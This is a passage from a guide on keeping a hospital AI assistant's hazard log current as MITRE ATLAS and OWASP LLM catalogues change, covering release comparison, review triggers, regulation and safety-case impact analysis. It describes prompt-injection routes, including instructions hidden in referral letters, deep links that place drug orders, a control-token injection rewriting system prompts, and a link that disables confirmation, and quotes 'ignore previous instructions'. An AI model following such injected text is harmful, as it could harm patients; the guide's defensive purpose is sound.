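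The more often a team compares releases, the fewer changes it has to read each time. Between the May and July releases of ATLAS, three techniques disappeared, MITRE added 11 techniques and sub-techniques and revised 11 others, and links changed in at least three more entries. The reader would have had at least 28 items to check, out of a catalogue of 178. Cunningham and Dotter report that ATLAS now comes out monthly. Comparing releases every month keeps each list about this short or shorter, while a team that waits two years gets a much longer one.

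### Why modification dates are a poor alarm

A simpler script that skipped the comparison and reported every entry with a recent modification date would produce an almost useless list from the July 2026 ATLAS file. Of the 178 techniques and sub-techniques, 156 (88%) have the modification date 27 May 2026, and the other 22 have later dates. If the hospital asked which entries MITRE had modified since the team cited them in November 2024, the script would list all 178.

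The techniques' modification date is that of the May release, as AICSR's copy of that release shows. MITRE probably reset the techniques' dates by adding the "platforms" field to all of them at once. Every technique and sub-technique in the July file has this field. The 16 tactics don't have it, and their modification dates range from October 2023 to November 2025.

The new file format might also explain the pattern, if MITRE moved the links to tactics and parent techniques out of the technique entries at the same time. Comparing the last release before May with the May release would show which fields changed. Either way, a change to the data's structure explains a single date on 156 entries much better than 156 separate content revisions would.

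Version 5.0.0 may have had a similar effect. It introduced the maturity field, as MITRE announced in September 2025, which would also have changed many entries at once. The July file can't show whether that release reset their dates. The May change also erased the dates of earlier revisions, some of which may have altered the meaning of an entry.

Modification dates can exaggerate changes, and they can also miss them. The entries that gained links to AML.T0115, for example, kept their May date. In its guide to the ATT&CK data, MITRE recommends against using modification dates to detect changes and suggests checking the list of released versions. A maintainer can do the same for ATLAS by waiting for a new release number, then comparing the text of the two releases to find what changed.

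### Comparing two editions of a PDF

OWASP's LLM list needs a different method because its numbers are ranks. A script that matched the 2025 and 2026 editions by number would pair System Prompt Leakage with Misinformation under LLM07 and report a new title and a completely rewritten description. It would make the same kind of mistake for eight of the ten entries.

The maintainer should match the subjects first. With ten entries in each edition, this is manageable by hand:

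1. Write down the titles in both editions without their numbers.
2. Read the opening definition of each old entry and find every new entry that covers any of the same subject. There may be one, several or none.
3. Read the full text of each matching pair, including examples and mitigations, and note what OWASP added or removed.
4. Look at the entries without a match. An old one may be withdrawn, and a new one may be added.
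5. Put the numbers back and mark the entries that OWASP renumbered.

The second step requires comparing definitions and examples as well as titles. Someone matching the 2023 and 2025 editions by title alone would find no successor to Insecure Plugin Design, the entry H-07 cites, and would class it as withdrawn. The definitions and examples show that Excessive Agency now covers part of the subject. "Merged" is the best single label, but the maintainer should also record that most of the material on how developers build a plugin was lost. H-07 cites the entry for that material.

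It helps if two people match the entries separately and then compare their results. They will probably agree on entries such as Supply Chain, but they might disagree about whether Misinformation replaced Overreliance. Disagreements are worth recording so that later readers know which classifications were close calls.

Software can still help with the third step by extracting the text of a matching pair and marking the differences. Text from a PDF often includes page headers, footnotes and hyphens from line breaks, so the maintainer should check any surprising difference against the original page.

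### Automatic filters for changes in meaning

A script can detect that a description has changed, but not whether the change matters. Teams with many changed entries may want to sort them automatically before anyone reads them, for example with text similarity scores or a language model.

A common similarity score is twice the number of matching words, divided by the total number of words in both texts. It is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no matching words. The July description of AML.T0053 has 187 words, of which 51 are in the paragraph on deep links. If MITRE's only change was to add that paragraph, the old version had 136 words, and the score is 2 × 136 / (136 + 187), or about 0.84.

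The harmless title change from "Poison Training Data" to "Training Data Poisoning" scores lower, at about 0.67 (2 × 2 / 6), because only two of the three words match in order. A filter that ignored everything above 0.8 would send the new title to a reader and hide the paragraph that casts doubt on one of the hospital's controls. Adding the word "not" to the 136-word version would give a score of about 0.996, although it could reverse the meaning of a sentence.

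Another method converts each text into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and measures how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction. This handles rewording better, and would probably rate the two titles on poisoned data as nearly the same. But one new paragraph in a long description may barely affect the result, so this method can miss the same kind of change that a word count misses.

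Similarity scores are more useful for suggesting successors to missing entries than for filtering changes, because a reader can reject a wrong suggestion but won't see a change that the filter wrongly hides. When AML.T0019 disappears, for example, the software can rank the new entries by their similarity to its old text, and the one on published poisoned datasets should come near the top.

The maintainer can give a language model both versions and ask which attacks, systems or conditions the new text covers that the old one didn't, and which it no longer covers. The model should quote the sentences its answer relies on, so a script can check that they appear in the text. This check catches invented quotations but not changes the model overlooked.

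Such a model might follow instructions in a threat catalogue instead of analysing them, because catalogues contain examples of attacks on models. The ATLAS entry on jailbreaks (AML.T0054) includes the phrase "ignore previous instructions", and the one on wasted resources (AML.T0034.002) includes an order to summarise a text 1,000 times. The maintainer should mark the catalogue text clearly as data and run the model without access to tools or to the hazard log.

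The model also can't assess whether a wider scope matters to the hospital without an accurate description of the hospital's system. Asking it only what changed in the text keeps the task small and makes the answer easier to check.

Before relying on a filter, the team should test it on the catalogue it will process. The team can take changed entries from past releases, have people classify them, and count how many changes of scope the filter misses. A missed change can leave a hazard record without a cause, while a false alarm adds some reading time. ATT&CK's changelogs are a convenient source of entries, but their "major" and "minor" labels can't replace the human classifications because they don't measure scope.

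Even if the filter finds every change of scope in a test of 30 known changes, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%, because a filter that misses 9.5% of changes has about a 5% chance of finding 30 in a row. This calculation assumes that the 30 changes resemble future ones, which is doubtful when MITRE starts covering a new kind of system.

Until a team has better results than that, it should use a filter only to sort the changes for reading. A person should still read every change to an entry that the log cites. For H-07, that means reading two ATLAS descriptions and whichever OWASP entries now cover insecure plugins, which is less work than testing the filter.

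## When a catalogue revision should trigger a review

After the maintainer has classified a change, the team must decide whether to reopen a hazard record. If it decides case by case, the decision will depend on the team's workload at the time. A re-review trigger is a condition, written down in advance, that requires someone to review a record again. Each trigger should specify an action, the person responsible and a deadline, so that an assessor can check whether the team followed it.

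### A trigger table

The team can only note the comparison, update the citation as a clerical change, review the records that cite the entry, or screen the whole system for the attack, whether or not any record cites the entry. The deadlines below are suggestions for the hospital and don't come from a standard. They run from the day the publisher releases the change. Severity is on the log's scale of 1 to 5.

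| Change | Action | Who decides | Deadline, severity 4–5 | Deadline, severity 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording corrected | None | Maintainer | None | None |
| Renamed | Clerical update | Maintainer | 30 days | 90 days |
| Renumbered, including a new OWASP rank | Clerical update | Maintainer | 30 days | 90 days |
| Scope narrowed | Clerical update, after checking that the entry still fits the cause | Maintainer, with a system engineer | 30 days | 90 days |
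| Withdrawn | Clerical update; the hazard stays open | Maintainer | 30 days | 90 days |
| Restored | Clerical update; if the text is wider than before, treat as "scope widened" | Maintainer | 30 days | 90 days |
| Scope widened | Review of the citing records, and screening for the added part | Clinical safety officer | 14 days | 60 days |
| Split or merged | Review of the citing records | Clinical safety officer | 14 days | 60 days |
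| Added | Screening of the whole system | Clinical safety officer, on an engineer's advice | 14 days | 60 days |
| ATLAS maturity raised to "Realized" | Review of the likelihood rating in the citing records | Clinical safety officer | 14 days | 60 days |
| Urgent incident report | Screening of the whole system | Clinical safety officer | 2 working days | 10 working days |

Clerical updates can wait because a pinned citation keeps its meaning when the catalogue changes. They still need a deadline, since people search by current titles and codes, and a reader who follows an old code with no version in a high-severity record may check the wrong controls.

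A narrowed or withdrawn entry needs no safety review, because the publisher's decision doesn't make the hospital's system any safer. The maintainer only has to check whether the citation still fits and, if not, keep the old pin or choose another entry. If the publisher's note shows that the content moved elsewhere, the change was really a merger or a split.

After a catalogue splits or merges an entry, someone has to choose a successor and read it, because it may cover attacks that the old entry left out. This can be quick: a team that had cited AML.T0058 for poisoned models would soon find AML.T0115.001, and if the text was much the same, the team could end the review there.

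A widened entry needs both a review and some screening. The new passage on deep links in AML.T0053 matters to H-07, which cites the entry, but it could also matter to a record about lost patient letters that doesn't cite it. A new entry has no citing records, so the team has to check whether the system has the features that the attack needs. The team can't yet know which hazard the attack would cause, so it should use the deadline for the worst harm the system could do, which is 14 days for the hospital's assistant.

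The maintainer can decide clerical matters alone but shouldn't decide that a new route to an overdose is unimportant. An engineer can check whether the assistant opens links. The clinical safety officer accepted the remaining risk in H-07 and can decide whether that acceptance still holds. If people disagree about the class of a change, the team should follow the row with the more demanding action.

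The deadlines depend on severity rather than the full risk rating because a revision usually makes the likelihood less certain. H-07 has a severity of 4 and a likelihood of 2. If the team set deadlines by multiplying the two, a likelihood that might be out of date could delay the review meant to correct it.

ATLAS comes out monthly, so a 14-day limit lets the team finish the serious cases before the next release, and a 60-day limit lets it handle the remaining cases from two releases together. The clock starts at publication because otherwise a team could avoid every deadline by not checking for new releases. If MITRE published the wider AML.T0053 on 31 July 2026, the review of H-07 was due on 14 August, and a comparison on 4 December would be 16 weeks late. The deadline applies only to the decision. If the team found that the assistant could open links, the officer would have to decide by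 the deadline whether it could keep its access to the ordering system while the engineers fixed the problem.

### Whether a new rank should trigger a review

In the table, a new OWASP rank counts as clerical work, but some people use the ranks to set priorities. In OWASP's September announcement, Michael Bargury, co-founder of the agent security company Zenity, says expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly on Excessive Agency, "now number three", and that this shows enterprises where to start. A team that took this advice a step further would re-baseline its risk register, reordering its own risks and perhaps changing their ratings to match OWASP's new order.

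There is some case for reviewing a hazard when its OWASP rank rises. The hospital's likelihood of 2 out of 5 is a guess by a few people about an event they have probably never seen, and people making such guesses easily overlook how often similar things happen elsewhere. OWASP's ranking draws on thousands of incidents, so it includes information the hospital lacks. A higher rank may also be the only change managers notice in a new edition, and a review it prompts can find a real fault even if the rank was a poor reason to start one.

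But a rank is relative. Suppose one kind of attack causes 50 incidents a year and two others cause 40 each. If the first causes 55 the next year and the others cause 60 each, it falls to third place even though it has become more common. The hospital couldn't work out a likelihood from the raw counts either, because nobody knows how many systems were exposed to each attack.

Re-baselining the register on the 2026 order would also have moved Improper Output Handling to the bottom, even though OWASP widened that entry's scope in the same edition. Commentators disagree on what the incident data support. Bargury sees the clearest agreement between the vote and the incidents on Excessive Agency, while Invicti reports full agreement on Sensitive Information Disclosure.

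A change of rank alone should therefore not change a rating or reopen a record. A team can reasonably use rank to decide which of two reviews to do first when the hazards are equally severe and the reviews equally overdue, or to decide where to begin if it has no hazard log yet. The incidents behind the rank are more useful than the rank, since one incident in a system much like the hospital's is a good reason to reopen H-07. Bargury's advice to limit what a fooled agent can reach before it acts also applies to the hospital's assistant, whatever rank OWASP gives the risk.

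In 2026 the two policies would have led to much of the same work, because OWASP changed the scope of most of the entries it moved, and the table already lists a wider scope as a trigger for review. The policies would differ more after an edition that only reordered the list.

### When the evidence for an attack changes

The maturity field in ATLAS is a better trigger than a rank because it describes one technique at a time. A move from "Demonstrated" to "Realized" means MITRE now knows of a real attack, not just a successful red-team exercise. Cunningham and Dotter report that the ATLAS website now has a maturity filter, and they recommend it for telling emerging threats from mature ones.

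MITRE (2026), in a report on the AI agent OpenClaw, calls maturity a proxy for real-world likelihood. The proxy is rough because a single incident anywhere is enough for "Realized", and further incidents don't change the label. It also can't reflect the controls in a particular hospital. A change in maturity level should therefore prompt a review of the likelihood rating, but it shouldn't raise the rating automatically.

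The reviewer should start with the reason for the existing rating. If the hospital chose 2 out of 5 because nobody had used hidden instructions against a real system, a move to "Realized" removes that reason. But if it chose 2 because few letters reach the assistant without a clerk reading them first, the rating may well stand. H-07 doesn't include a reason, so the reviewer would have to ask the people who set the rating, who may have left. Writing the reason beside the rating would avoid this.

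A move from "Feasible" to "Demonstrated" deserves the same review if the team based its rating on the attack being theoretical. For H-07, the change would add little because the hospital had already run its own test with doctored letters in 2024.

ATLAS 4.7.0 had no maturity field, so the first comparison with a current file will show a new value for every technique. The team should store these as starting values without opening reviews, because they don't represent increases. The one exception is H-07, because AML.T0051, the parent of one of its codes, is already at "Realized". It is worth finding out whether the real incidents involved instructions hidden in documents.

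### Urgent reports between releases

Even a catalogue updated monthly can be too slow when an attack works against widely used software. Cunningham and Dotter describe a rapid response process that MITRE set up for such events, and the OpenClaw report shows how it works. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can act across a user's systems without continuous human oversight. The report covers four cases from 25 January to 3 February 2026 and includes seven new techniques. MITRE published it on 9 February, six days after the latest case.

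The hospital doesn't use OpenClaw, but two of the cases raise questions about H-07.

In the 3 February case, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid a prompt injection in a web page. The injected text imitated OpenClaw's control tokens, the markers that label the parts of a model's input. This led the model to call a tool that could run commands, and the resulting script added instructions to the agent's future system prompts. A referral letter could also contain such markers, so the hospital's engineers should find out whether the assistant removes them from scanned text.

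In the case of 1 February, one click on a crafted link let an attacker change the agent's configuration. The attacker could then switch off the step where a user confirms an action. H-07 relies on a similar step, the pharmacist's check before release. An attacker who controls the assistant can't remove that check if the ordering system enforces it. But if the check is only a setting in the assistant, the attacker might be able to switch it off, and two of the record's controls could fail together.

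These are good questions, but the report is weaker evidence of danger than the word "incidents" suggests. Security researchers were behind all four cases, and MITRE doesn't describe any harm by criminals in them. The cases show that the attacks work, but they don't show how often anyone uses them. MITRE lists the mitigations for three of the techniques, including the one for changing an agent's configuration, as "Still Under Investigation", so a team that finds it is exposed to one of those techniques has to choose its own interim measure.

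Early reports are also awkward to cite. The table of techniques in this one gives titles but no codes. The technique titled "Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application" is apparently AML.T0093, but its title in the July data file contains "Prompt Infiltration", so a search for the earlier title would miss it. The four case studies do have codes, AML.CS0048 to AML.CS0051, so the maintainer can cite those and return to the record when the next release comes out.

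The team can't screen its system after every alarming story. It could limit this trigger to reports about a product or component it uses, a system with the same kind of access as its own, or the failure of a control that its log relies on. The OpenClaw report meets the last condition because of the confirmation step. Other reports can wait for the next catalogue release.

### How often to look

The table determines what happens after someone notices a change, but the team also has to decide when to review the log and how many records to check. It could review the whole log at every catalogue release, review it on fixed dates, or review only the records whose cited entries have changed.

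In a hypothetical log of 60 records that each take 30 minutes to review, a full review takes 30 hours. Repeating it for twelve monthly ATLAS releases takes 360 hours a year, or nine 40-hour weeks. If each release materially changes one cited entry, and three records cite that entry, reviewing only those records takes 1.5 hours per release, or 18 hours a year.

The 18 hours don't include finding the changes. There are at least 28 ATLAS items to check between the May and July 2026 releases, or about 14 a month. At five minutes each, checking them adds about 14 hours a year.

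| Policy | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Full review at every monthly release | 360 |
| Full review every quarter | 120 |
| Full review once a year | 30 |
| Targeted review, without reading the changes | 18 |
| Targeted review, including reading the changes | 32 |
| Targeted review, reading the changes, and one full review a year | 62 |

A full review at every release finds the most problems in principle, including records with missing or mistaken codes. But reviewers who open the same 60 records every month and nearly always find nothing to change will soon approve them without much thought. A hospital could spend nine weeks a year on these reviews and gain little beyond updated review dates.

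An annual review takes little work and is easy to plan, but if a publisher makes a change the day after, nobody will review it for almost a year. If the hospital held its review each January, nobody would consider the July change to AML.T0053 until more than five months after MITRE made it.

Targeted review takes little time because it leaves most of the log unopened. At three records a month, it would cover at most 36 of the 60 records in a year, leaving at least 24 unread. If some of those describe an attack in free text without a code, no catalogue change will lead anyone to them. Targeted review also misses changes in the hospital's own system, attacks that no catalogue covers yet, and a series of small edits that each looked harmless. It would miss new catalogue entries too, so the trigger table has a separate row for them.

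The last policy in the table is probably the best for this log, and it takes about a sixth as much time as monthly full reviews. *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices*, guidance from the British standards body BSI for medical device makers, similarly recommends reviews at defined intervals, plus ad hoc reviews when the state of the art changes or new risks emerge.

These hours depend on invented inputs. If a release changed ten cited entries, each used by three records, that month's targeted review would take 15 hours, still half as long as a full review. The estimate of 30 minutes per record may also be too low for targeted reviews, because they concentrate on records with something to investigate. For example, finding out whether the assistant can open links could take an engineer half a day.

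### What standards and law require

None of ISO 14971, DCB0129, IEC 61508 and Article 9 of the EU AI Act lists a revised threat catalogue as a reason for review. The three standards could hardly have mentioned these catalogues, since the current texts of IEC 61508 (2010), DCB0129 (2018) and ISO 14971 (2019) predate the ATLAS website, which MITRE launched in 2021. They differ in how far they oblige a team to act on outside knowledge in general.

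ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, goes furthest. Clause 10.1, quoted in Outsourced Pharma's *Closing The Loop On Risk Management With ISO 14971:2019*, requires manufacturers to "actively collect and review information" about a device during and after production, so waiting for complaints isn't enough. According to BSI's *Production, post-production and the new ISO 14971*, the sources include users, the supply chain, public information about similar products, and the generally acknowledged state of the art, such as new or revised standards.

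The manufacturer then has to determine whether the information reveals an unidentified hazard, makes an estimated risk unacceptable, upsets the balance of benefit and risk, or shows that the state of the art has changed. If so, it must review the risk management file and decide whether to reassess any risk or add controls. A new ATLAS technique that works against document-reading assistants plausibly counts as public information about similar products. A manufacturer of such an assistant would struggle to justify never checking ATLAS, although it could justify a different schedule from the hospital's. BSI adds that the risk management plan must cover setting up this system for collecting and reviewing information, so the plan is a natural place for a trigger table.

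DCB0129 requires manufacturers of health IT to review safety concerns and incidents reported after deployment, and to repeat the risk assessment when they modify the software. A new edition of the OWASP list is neither a report about the product nor a modification of it. DCB0160, which applies to the organisations that deploy such systems, has a related gap. *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 4* (2025), by the clinical safety consultancy Safehand, points out that DCB0160's maintenance requirements appear to cover only modifications or updates of the deployed system. In Safehand's experience, new hazards also arise when a hospital uses an unchanged system more widely or differently. By the same reasoning, new hazards can arise when attackers learn something new about an unchanged system.

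This may change. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), the directory entry for DCB0129, still lists the 2018 version as active but gives 11 September 2026 as the closing date of a consultation on both standards. NHS England's earlier focus groups wanted stronger monitoring after implementation. Health and care bodies must currently "have regard to" the standards, but amendments to the law now allow future versions to require compliance, including from IT providers.

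Under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic and software systems that perform safety functions, a modification begins with an authorised request that sets out the proposed change, the reasons for it and the hazards it may affect. Those reasons can include faults found in use and new safety legislation. An impact analysis then determines how much of the earlier safety work the team must repeat. A catalogue revision would enter this process only if a review had already concluded that the system should change, so the standard is more useful for managing the change than for deciding when a revision should trigger a review.

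Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to run a risk management system throughout the AI system's life, and to review and update it regularly and systematically. The risk management system must cover known and reasonably foreseeable risks. A provider would struggle to argue that an attack was unforeseeable after MITRE had published it, but the article doesn't set a review interval or mention any catalogue.

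Article 9 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, which include the medical device rules. Standards that would spell out the duty are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only the harmonised standard on quality management has come out.

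Even then, a supplier that sells a medical assistant in the EU may not have to meet all of Article 9. The amended Act allows the Commission to limit some requirements, including those in Article 9, where product law already gives equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify where. If a high-risk system is already on the market before the requirements apply, it generally has to meet them only after a significant change in its design, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A new ATLAS release isn't a design change, but a supplier that responded to one by rebuilding the link between its assistant and a hospital's ordering system would have to check whether the rebuilt product now falls under the Act.

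## How to trace a changed entry through hazards, controls and the safety case

When a trigger fires, the reviewer has one changed catalogue entry and a deadline. The reviewer then does a change impact analysis to identify the records, controls, evidence and arguments the change affects. The hospital's team has to do this for AML.T0053 because MITRE widened it to cover deep links.

The analysis has six steps:

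1. Search the log for the entry's code, for its parent and sub-techniques, and for any earlier or later code of the same entry.
2. Search again for the old and new titles, and for plain words from the new text, such as "link" or "launch".
3. Mark the link between each record found and the changed entry as suspect.
4. Ask whether the record's cause, likelihood, severity, controls, test evidence and place in the safety argument still hold.
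5. Wherever the answer is no or uncertain, mark the links to whatever depends on that item as suspect too, and follow them.
6. Write down each decision, with its reason, and clear the mark.

A suspect link is a trace link that someone has marked as unconfirmed because one of its ends has changed. The record may still be sound. In a spreadsheet, a column with the changed entry, its new release and the date is enough, as long as anyone who opens the record can see it. Otherwise an assessor could rely on H-07 while an engineer is still checking whether one of its controls works.

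The mark belongs on the individual citation, not the whole record. H-07 cites three entries, and the new text on deep links directly affects only one. If the team marked all of H-07, a later reader couldn't tell which citation had prompted the review or whether the reviewer had looked at the right one.

### Six questions about H-07

The review of H-07 can end if the assistant can't open links, or if no application on its machine would change an order in response to a link.

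Suppose instead that the assistant can open links and runs on a ward workstation. The ordering system's desktop program on that workstation accepts links that open an order form, fill in the dose and submit it. Suppose also that the only instructions in the doctored letters from the 2024 test were to use the ordering tool.

| Does this still hold? | Answer for H-07 |
|---|---|
| Cause | No. The record covers an order placed with the assistant's tool, and a link is another way to place one |
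| Likelihood | Uncertain until the team has checked the controls |
| Severity | Yes. The patient would receive the same wrong dose |
| Controls | The fixed tool list doesn't restrict links. The pharmacist's check may or may not cover these orders |
| Test evidence | The result is still true, but nobody tested a letter that contained a link |
| Safety argument | Any claim that rests on the tool list has lost its support |

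The pharmacist's check needs the most work. If the ordering system holds every order until a pharmacist releases it, the check still protects the patient. But the hospital may have set up the system to hold only orders from the assistant's own account. An order the assistant places through the desktop program could then carry the logged-in clinician's name and go straight to the ward.

A new route raises the likelihood rating only if it is easier than the routes the team has already counted. If the pharmacist sees every order, a link gives the attacker little that the ordering tool didn't already offer, so the rating of 2 out of 5 may stand. If these orders bypass the pharmacist, the main reason for a low rating no longer applies.

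The 2024 test result is still accurate, but it is no longer sufficient evidence. In *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, Jaradat and Graydon write that changes to a system's design, operation or environment can invalidate evidence. Attackers' knowledge is part of that environment. The hospital can keep the old result in the record, but it needs a new test with links in the letters before it can claim that hidden instructions don't lead to orders.

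The fixed tool list may also appear in records that don't cite AML.T0053. Suppose another record covers patient letters sent to the wrong person, and its main control is that the assistant has no email tool. A link that opens the workstation's email program with an address and text filled in might also bypass that control. Searching for the code would miss this record, but the reviewer can find it by tracing the weakened control back to every hazard that relies on it, which is why step 5 follows links in both directions.

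### When to stop

Almost everything in a safety case is connected to everything else, so a reviewer who follows every link will reread all of it. On each path, the reviewer can stop at the first item that would still hold even if every suspect item before it were wrong. The severity rating in H-07 is such an item, since a wrong dose does the same harm however the order got into the system. The analysis is finished when no suspect links remain, or when each remaining one has an action, an owner and a date. If time runs out before then, the remaining links should stay marked as suspect.

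Sometimes the team can stop sooner. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, expect engineers to explore a change only until they can settle on a suitable repair. If the hospital decides to block the assistant from opening links, the team doesn't have to estimate the long-term likelihood of an attack through them. It still has to decide what to do until the block is in place, and it has to analyse the block as a separate change. For example, if the assistant had been using links to fetch earlier letters, the block would leave it with less information for drafting orders.

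Many reviews will end with no change to the record. That decision needs as much support as any other, because a wrong "not affected" ends the search on that path. Kelly and McDermid suggest noting such decisions on the safety argument itself, with the justification. A form for the hazard log could look like this, for the case where the assistant can't open links:

| Field | Entry for H-07 |
|---|---|
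| Change considered | AML.T0053, from ATLAS 4.7.0 to 2026.07: deep links and similar mechanisms added |
| What the attack needs | The assistant can open a link, or make the operating system open one |
| Finding | It can't, because it runs on a server with no desktop applications and no command for opening links |
| Evidence | Server configuration, and a test on 4 December 2026 in which three kinds of link failed to open |
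| Decision | No change to cause, rating or controls |
| Decided by | Names of the engineer and the clinical safety officer |
| Reopen if | The assistant moves to another machine, or gets a browser or a new tool |

The line on what the attack needs is the most useful one because an assessor can test it. Writing only "Reviewed, not applicable" would be quicker, but nobody could check it later.

### How a change spreads through the safety argument

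The sixth question, about the safety argument, is the hardest to answer from a hazard log alone. Safety cases are often long prose documents in which a claim can depend on an assumption many pages earlier. Kelly and McDermid developed a method for this problem that uses the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). GSN shows an argument as a diagram of its claims, the evidence for them, and the context in which they apply, including assumptions and references to outside documents.

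A small part of the hospital's argument might have this structure:

```
Claim A: the risk of a wrong dose from the assistant is acceptable
   Context: attack routes considered (AML.T0053, ATLAS 4.7.0)

   Claim B: the assistant can act only through approved tools
      Evidence: 2024 test with doctored letters

   Claim C: a pharmacist stops wrong doses before release
      Evidence: audit of pharmacists' checks
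```

The method has a damage phase and a recovery phase. In the damage phase, engineers recognise that something in the real world challenges the safety case, find the items in the diagram that it challenges, and trace the effects. In the recovery phase they choose a repair and carry it out.

How far a challenge spreads depends on where it starts. If the 2024 test turns out to be faulty, the challenge spreads up to Claim B and then to Claim A. Claim C and the audit aren't affected unless something else connects them to the test. A challenge to context spreads further because claims inherit the context of the claims above them. The context belongs to Claim A, so a new attack route calls into question Claim A, Claims B and C beneath it, and both pieces of evidence.

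Kelly and McDermid's example of a challenged context resembles a catalogue revision. A safety case argues that a nuclear plant meets every principle in a regulator's published list, and the regulator then revises or extends the list. This changes the basis of the argument, even though the plant is the same.

These rules identify what a change could affect. An engineer then reviews those items and decides which the change does affect. Kelly and McDermid call their approach pessimistic for this reason, and they don't think software can make the decision. Their tool prompts the engineer to consider each possible effect, and the engineer chooses which paths to follow.

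The hospital could shorten its lists by attaching the context to Claim B, since AML.T0053 is about misuse of tools. The rules would then flag Claim B, the test and Claim A, but not the pharmacist's check. That would be a mistake here, because an order placed through a link might never reach the pharmacist. Attaching a catalogue citation to a narrow claim saves work only if the attack can't affect the other claims, and a later edition of the catalogue may change that.

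#### A reactor's response time

Kelly and McDermid test their method on part of the argument for a nuclear reactor's computer-based control system. The claim is that the system responds within 5 seconds. The main evidence is a code analysis, which gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and tests, in which the slowest response took 2.4 seconds. Engineers then learn that the software they used for the analysis had a flaw.

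The challenge spreads from the analysis results to the 2.7-second claim, and possibly to the 5-second claim. It may stop there, since the tests still support the 5-second claim and leave a wide margin. The engineers could accept the damage, but the argument would be weaker because tests show only the slowest response observed, not the slowest possible. Kelly and McDermid think the best repair is probably to rerun the analysis with corrected software. The engineers would then work from the top down, restating any claim whose number had changed. If the new worst case were 2.9 seconds, the 2.7-second claim would need rewording, but the 5-second claim would not.

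The example shows two ways to build an argument that still holds after a change. One is a safety margin, like the gap between 2.7 and 5 seconds. The other is to support a claim with independent kinds of evidence. Two controls are independent only if one event can't defeat both. The tool list and the pharmacist in H-07 may not meet that condition, even though they are very different controls, because a link that places an order under a clinician's name might defeat both.

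#### Repairing the argument

Kelly and McDermid suggest asking whether the team can weaken the requirement, restrict the context or find more evidence. For H-07, weakening the requirement would require the clinical safety officer to accept a higher risk of wrong doses, which is hard to defend when a technical fix exists. The team could restrict the context by moving the assistant to a server with no desktop applications. It could also find more evidence by testing that the ordering system sends every order to a pharmacist, whichever program created it. The last two options would work well together, and neither would change Claim A.

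The diagram is useful only if it matches the written safety case, and it leaves out some dependencies, such as one analysis that takes its numbers from another. Engineers have to trace those separately before they use the diagram. Kelly and McDermid also report that anything beyond a trivially simple example needs software support. They don't measure how many affected claims engineers find with and without the method, so the argument for it rests on its logic and on worked examples. That argument is strong enough to justify using the method if a team already has a GSN diagram. A team with 60 hazard records and a short safety case in prose can get much of the benefit by writing, next to each claim, which records and tests it depends on.

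### New entries that no record cites

A search for records that cite a new entry finds nothing, which can be mistaken for proof that the entry has no effect on the system. Instead, the team has to screen the new entry against a description of what the system contains.

That description can fit on a page or two. It should list the system's components, including models, tools, memory and the machines they run on; who can send it input or change its parts; and what data it reads, stores and passes on. For each new entry, the reviewer then asks:

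1. Which component, access or data does the attack need, and does the system have it?
2. If it does, what could the attack make this system do, and is that an existing hazard?
3. If it is, does the record already include this cause? If it isn't, should the log have a new record?

AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110) needs a tool that an attacker can alter. Suppose the hospital built the ordering link but gets its drug-interaction lookup tool from a supplier that updates it remotely. The attack is then possible, and an altered lookup tool could cause the assistant to draft an overdose, which would leave a wrong dose in the ordering system. H-07 already covers that state, so the team adds a cause to H-07 and checks whether the controls work against it. The fixed tool list doesn't prevent the attack, because the altered tool is on the list.

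Stealing a web session cookie (AML.T0113) leads to a different hazard. If clinicians use the assistant through a browser, a thief with a clinician's cookie could read referral letters. The hazard is that an outsider can see patients' letters, even if every dose is correct. If no existing record covers that state, the log needs a new one. Defining a hazard as a state of the system is useful here because a new attack needs its own record only when it leads to a state the log doesn't already cover. Otherwise, it is added as another cause of an existing hazard.

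MITRE's "platforms" field can help a maintainer answer the first question faster by suggesting which entries to read first, but using it to skip entries is risky for this system. Its values include Predictive AI, Generative AI, Agentic AI and Enterprise. Because the hospital's assistant is an agent, a maintainer might screen only the entries marked "Agentic AI" and miss Search Open Technical Databases (AML.T0000). MITRE marks that entry only as "Enterprise", even though it is about attackers who research how an organisation uses AI. Someone planning a doctored letter might well begin by reading a conference paper by the hospital's staff. Even entries marked only "Predictive AI" could be relevant if the software that turns scanned letters into text is a predictive model.

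When the answer to the first question is no, the team should record what was missing, such as "no web browser" or "no memory between sessions", in searchable form. If the hospital later gives the assistant a browser, the maintainer can find every entry the team dismissed for that reason. Without those notes, the team would have to screen the whole catalogue again.

### Missed records and false alarms

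An impact analysis can miss a record that the change affects or flag one that the change doesn't affect. Recall and precision reflect these errors. Recall is the share of affected records that the analysis flags, and precision is the share of flagged records that are affected.

Suppose a catalogue entry changes and the analysis flags 14 of the 60 records in a log. A full review later finds that the change affected nine records, eight of which the analysis had flagged. The analysis therefore raised six false alarms and missed one affected record, so its precision is 8/14, or 0.57, and its recall is 8/9, or 0.89.

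The missed record matters more than the six false alarms, which take three hours to review at 30 minutes each. The missed record might describe a hazard whose main control no longer works, and the problem could remain until the next full review. It is also the harder error to notice, because a reviewer soon discovers a false alarm by opening the record but has no prompt to open the missed one.

That doesn't justify flagging everything. All 60 records would give a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.15, and would take 30 hours to review instead of seven. Researchers combine the two measures in an F-score, where the weight β states how many times more important recall is than precision:

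F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

| Weight on recall | Flag 14 records | Flag all 60 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| β = 5 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| β = 10 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

Flagging 14 records is better if recall counts five times as much as precision, but flagging all 60 is better if recall counts ten times as much. The weight depends on the harm a missed record could do, so no formula can supply it. For hazards of severity 4 or 5, it makes sense to flag even records that only share a component or a control with the changed entry, and for the rest to flag only records that cite the entry directly.

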